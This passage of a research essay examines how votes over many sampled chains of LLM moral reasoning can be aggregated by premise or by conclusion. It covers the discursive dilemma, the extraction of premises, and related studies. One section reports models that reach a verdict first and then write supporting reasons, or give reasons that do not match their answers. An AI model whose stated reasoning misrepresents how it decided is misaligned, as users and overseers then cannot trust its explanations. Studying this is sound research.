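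For rankings, this procedure picks the most likely one under Young's model of errors. Jung, Welleck and colleagues (*Maieutic Prompting*, 2022) used a similar procedure on true-or-false commonsense questions. They had GPT-3 explain why each answer might be right, then explain why those explanations might be true or false. A solver then chose the truth values that best fitted the model's confidence in the statements and the logical links between them. On three benchmarks, this was about 9 to 15 percentage points more accurate than self-consistency. However, the method also generated different explanations and used a second model to check how they were related, so the gain can't be credited to the aggregation rule alone.

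The hospital could instead require more than two thirds of the votes, as it could for rankings of three options. That would rule out inconsistency, but each majority here is exactly two thirds, so the hospital would accept nothing.

### Whether more chains would help

If the chains are fallible attempts at a right answer, premise-based voting can be more accurate. Suppose both premises are true and each chain judges each of them correctly 60% of the time, independently. Only 36% of chains will then conclude "wrong", so with enough chains, conclusion-based voting will almost certainly return the false verdict, "not wrong", while premise-based voting will almost certainly return the true one. If either premise is false, both procedures will almost certainly return the correct verdict, "not wrong". When both premises are true, conclusion-based voting succeeds only if each chain judges each premise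 correctly more than about 71% of the time.

This argument assumes that the model judges each premise correctly more often than not, but nobody can check this for a premise like "the promise is binding".

Drawing more samples can make the dilemma disappear or make it almost certain, depending on how often the model accepts each premise. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, prove that under mild conditions, as the number of voters grows, the highest possible chance of the dilemma is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters, or stays roughly constant. Their voters can have different and correlated starting views, whereas samples under one prompt are independent draws from one distribution, which makes the outcome easier to predict. If a model accepts each premise 80% of the time, independently, 64%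 of its chains conclude "wrong" and the dilemma disappears as the sample grows. At 60%, the dilemma becomes almost certain. At 50%, about a quarter of large samples with an odd number of chains will contain it.

Liu and Xia also note that researchers have little data on how often the paradox occurs, because its usual settings, such as courts, produce few cases and keep many of them private. Sampled chains would be much easier to collect.

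### Extracting premises from text

No published experiment seems to have extracted premises from a model's repeated moral answers and voted on them. The closest is *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026), in which the voters were people. It used comments on 600 divisive posts from the Reddit forum that Yuan and colleagues also used. For each comment, GPT-5.1 recorded whether the commenter thought the poster had caused harm, had intended it, had shown empathy and had apologised. It also scored the quality of the comment's reasoning, which set the comment's weight in the vote.

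A solver then chose the four answers that conflicted with the least total weight. Munir and colleagues imposed no logical links between the four questions, so this amounts to a separate weighted majority vote on each. A fixed rule turned the answers into a verdict. For example, if there was harm and it was intentional, the poster was to blame.

The new verdict differed from Reddit's on 372 posts, or 62%. This figure doesn't measure how often discursive dilemmas occurred, because Reddit's verdict came from the single highest-scoring comment rather than a majority of comments, and the commenters had never agreed to the fixed rule. Most of the changes were from clearing the poster to blaming them. Munir and colleagues attribute this to better arguments and less herd behaviour. The rule itself may be part of the cause, because separate votes on harm and intent can find both even when few individual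 commenters find both. On a sample of 50 posts, independent reviewers agreed with the new verdict 86% of the time, so the stricter verdicts weren't obviously unreasonable.

Extraction adds its own errors. Human reviewers accepted 81% of GPT-5.1's readings of 400 comments, and in 7% the model had wrongly attributed something to the poster. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, had a model pick out reasons from a list of 16, such as saving the most lives or protecting the vulnerable. About 15% of the reasons it reported were not in the human annotations, and it missed about 14% of the annotated reasons. Its labels also record which considerations a chain mentions, but voting on reasons requires knowing whether a particular claim is accepted in the chain.

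Chains may also rely on different premises. In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) identified shared steps in mathematics by having GPT-5.2 extract the intermediate conclusions that recur in correct solutions, an average of 6.8 per problem. Correct solutions contained a larger share of these steps than incorrect ones, by 17 to 34 percentage points depending on the model. Yan and colleagues used the steps as a training reward, not to choose an answer. Their method also starts by discarding every incorrect solution, which nobody can do for the nurse's case.

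An experimenter can ask for the steps directly, as in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), where the prompt requests numbered reasoning steps, typically two to five, and then a final judgment. This makes the steps easier to find, but the model still chooses what they are about. An experimenter who asks every chain the same questions ("Is the promise binding?", "Does an emergency excuse breaking it?") gets comparable votes, but also tells the model which considerations matter. A chain that would have reasoned only from the patient's safety now has to include an answer about the promise. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that some problems don't divide into premises and conclusions.

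Many chains will also leave some premises out. If a chain concludes that the promise isn't binding, that settles its verdict, whether or not there is an emergency. Suppose each of the 20 chains that conclude "not wrong" mentions only the premise it rejects. Each premise then has ten votes for it and ten against, so neither has a majority, even though the verdicts haven't changed. In the original example, premise-based voting returned "wrong" only because those 20 chains also accepted a premise that made no difference to their verdicts. If the experimenter has to prompt the model for these extra judgments, they may be less carefully reasoned than the ones that settled the verdict, but premise-based voting counts them equally.

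### When the reasons did not produce the verdict

Premise-based voting is most attractive when the model derives its verdict from the premises. A model may instead settle on a verdict first and then write reasons to support it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva devised a test for one sign of this, which they call early commitment. A second model reads the first model's reasoning, ignores any summary of the story and checks whether a verdict appears in the first third of the analysis, before the other side has been properly considered. An early verdict makes the later reasons weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer, though it doesn't prove they are irrelevant.

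A model's reasons also depend on when it gives them. Samway and colleagues gave a range of models 640 trolley problems in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The models tended to appeal to duties and fairness when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences, such as the number of lives saved, when they explained a choice afterwards. An experimenter who takes premises from explanations given after the verdict will therefore get different ballots from one who takes them from the reasoning before it. Either set may omit what determined the choice.

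Sometimes the written reasons don't support the answer. Jung and colleagues read 100 of GPT-3's answers to commonsense questions and found a considerable number in which the explanation didn't logically lead to the answer. GPT-3 is old, but current models can be checked for this too. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) had four models vote on which answer each chain of thought supported, and compared the result with the answer the chain gave. The method doesn't depend on the subject, though the paper didn't use moral questions.

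When chains state reasons that don't match their verdicts, the result can look like a discursive dilemma. Suppose all 30 chains accept both premises and the rule, but 20 of them still answer "not wrong", perhaps because of an unstated concern for the patient. Premise-based voting returns "wrong" and conclusion-based voting returns "not wrong", as in the original example, but here the 20 chains are each inconsistent.

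An experiment on sampled moral chains could separate the two problems by calculating three verdicts for each dilemma:

- the majority of the verdicts that the chains state
- the majority of the verdicts that each chain's own premises imply
- the verdict that the majorities on the premises imply

If the first two verdicts differ, the stated reasons don't match the stated verdicts, and if the last two differ, the result is a discursive dilemma. In the example with the unstated concern, the second and third verdicts are both "wrong", so the conflict comes entirely from chains whose conclusions don't follow from their reasons.
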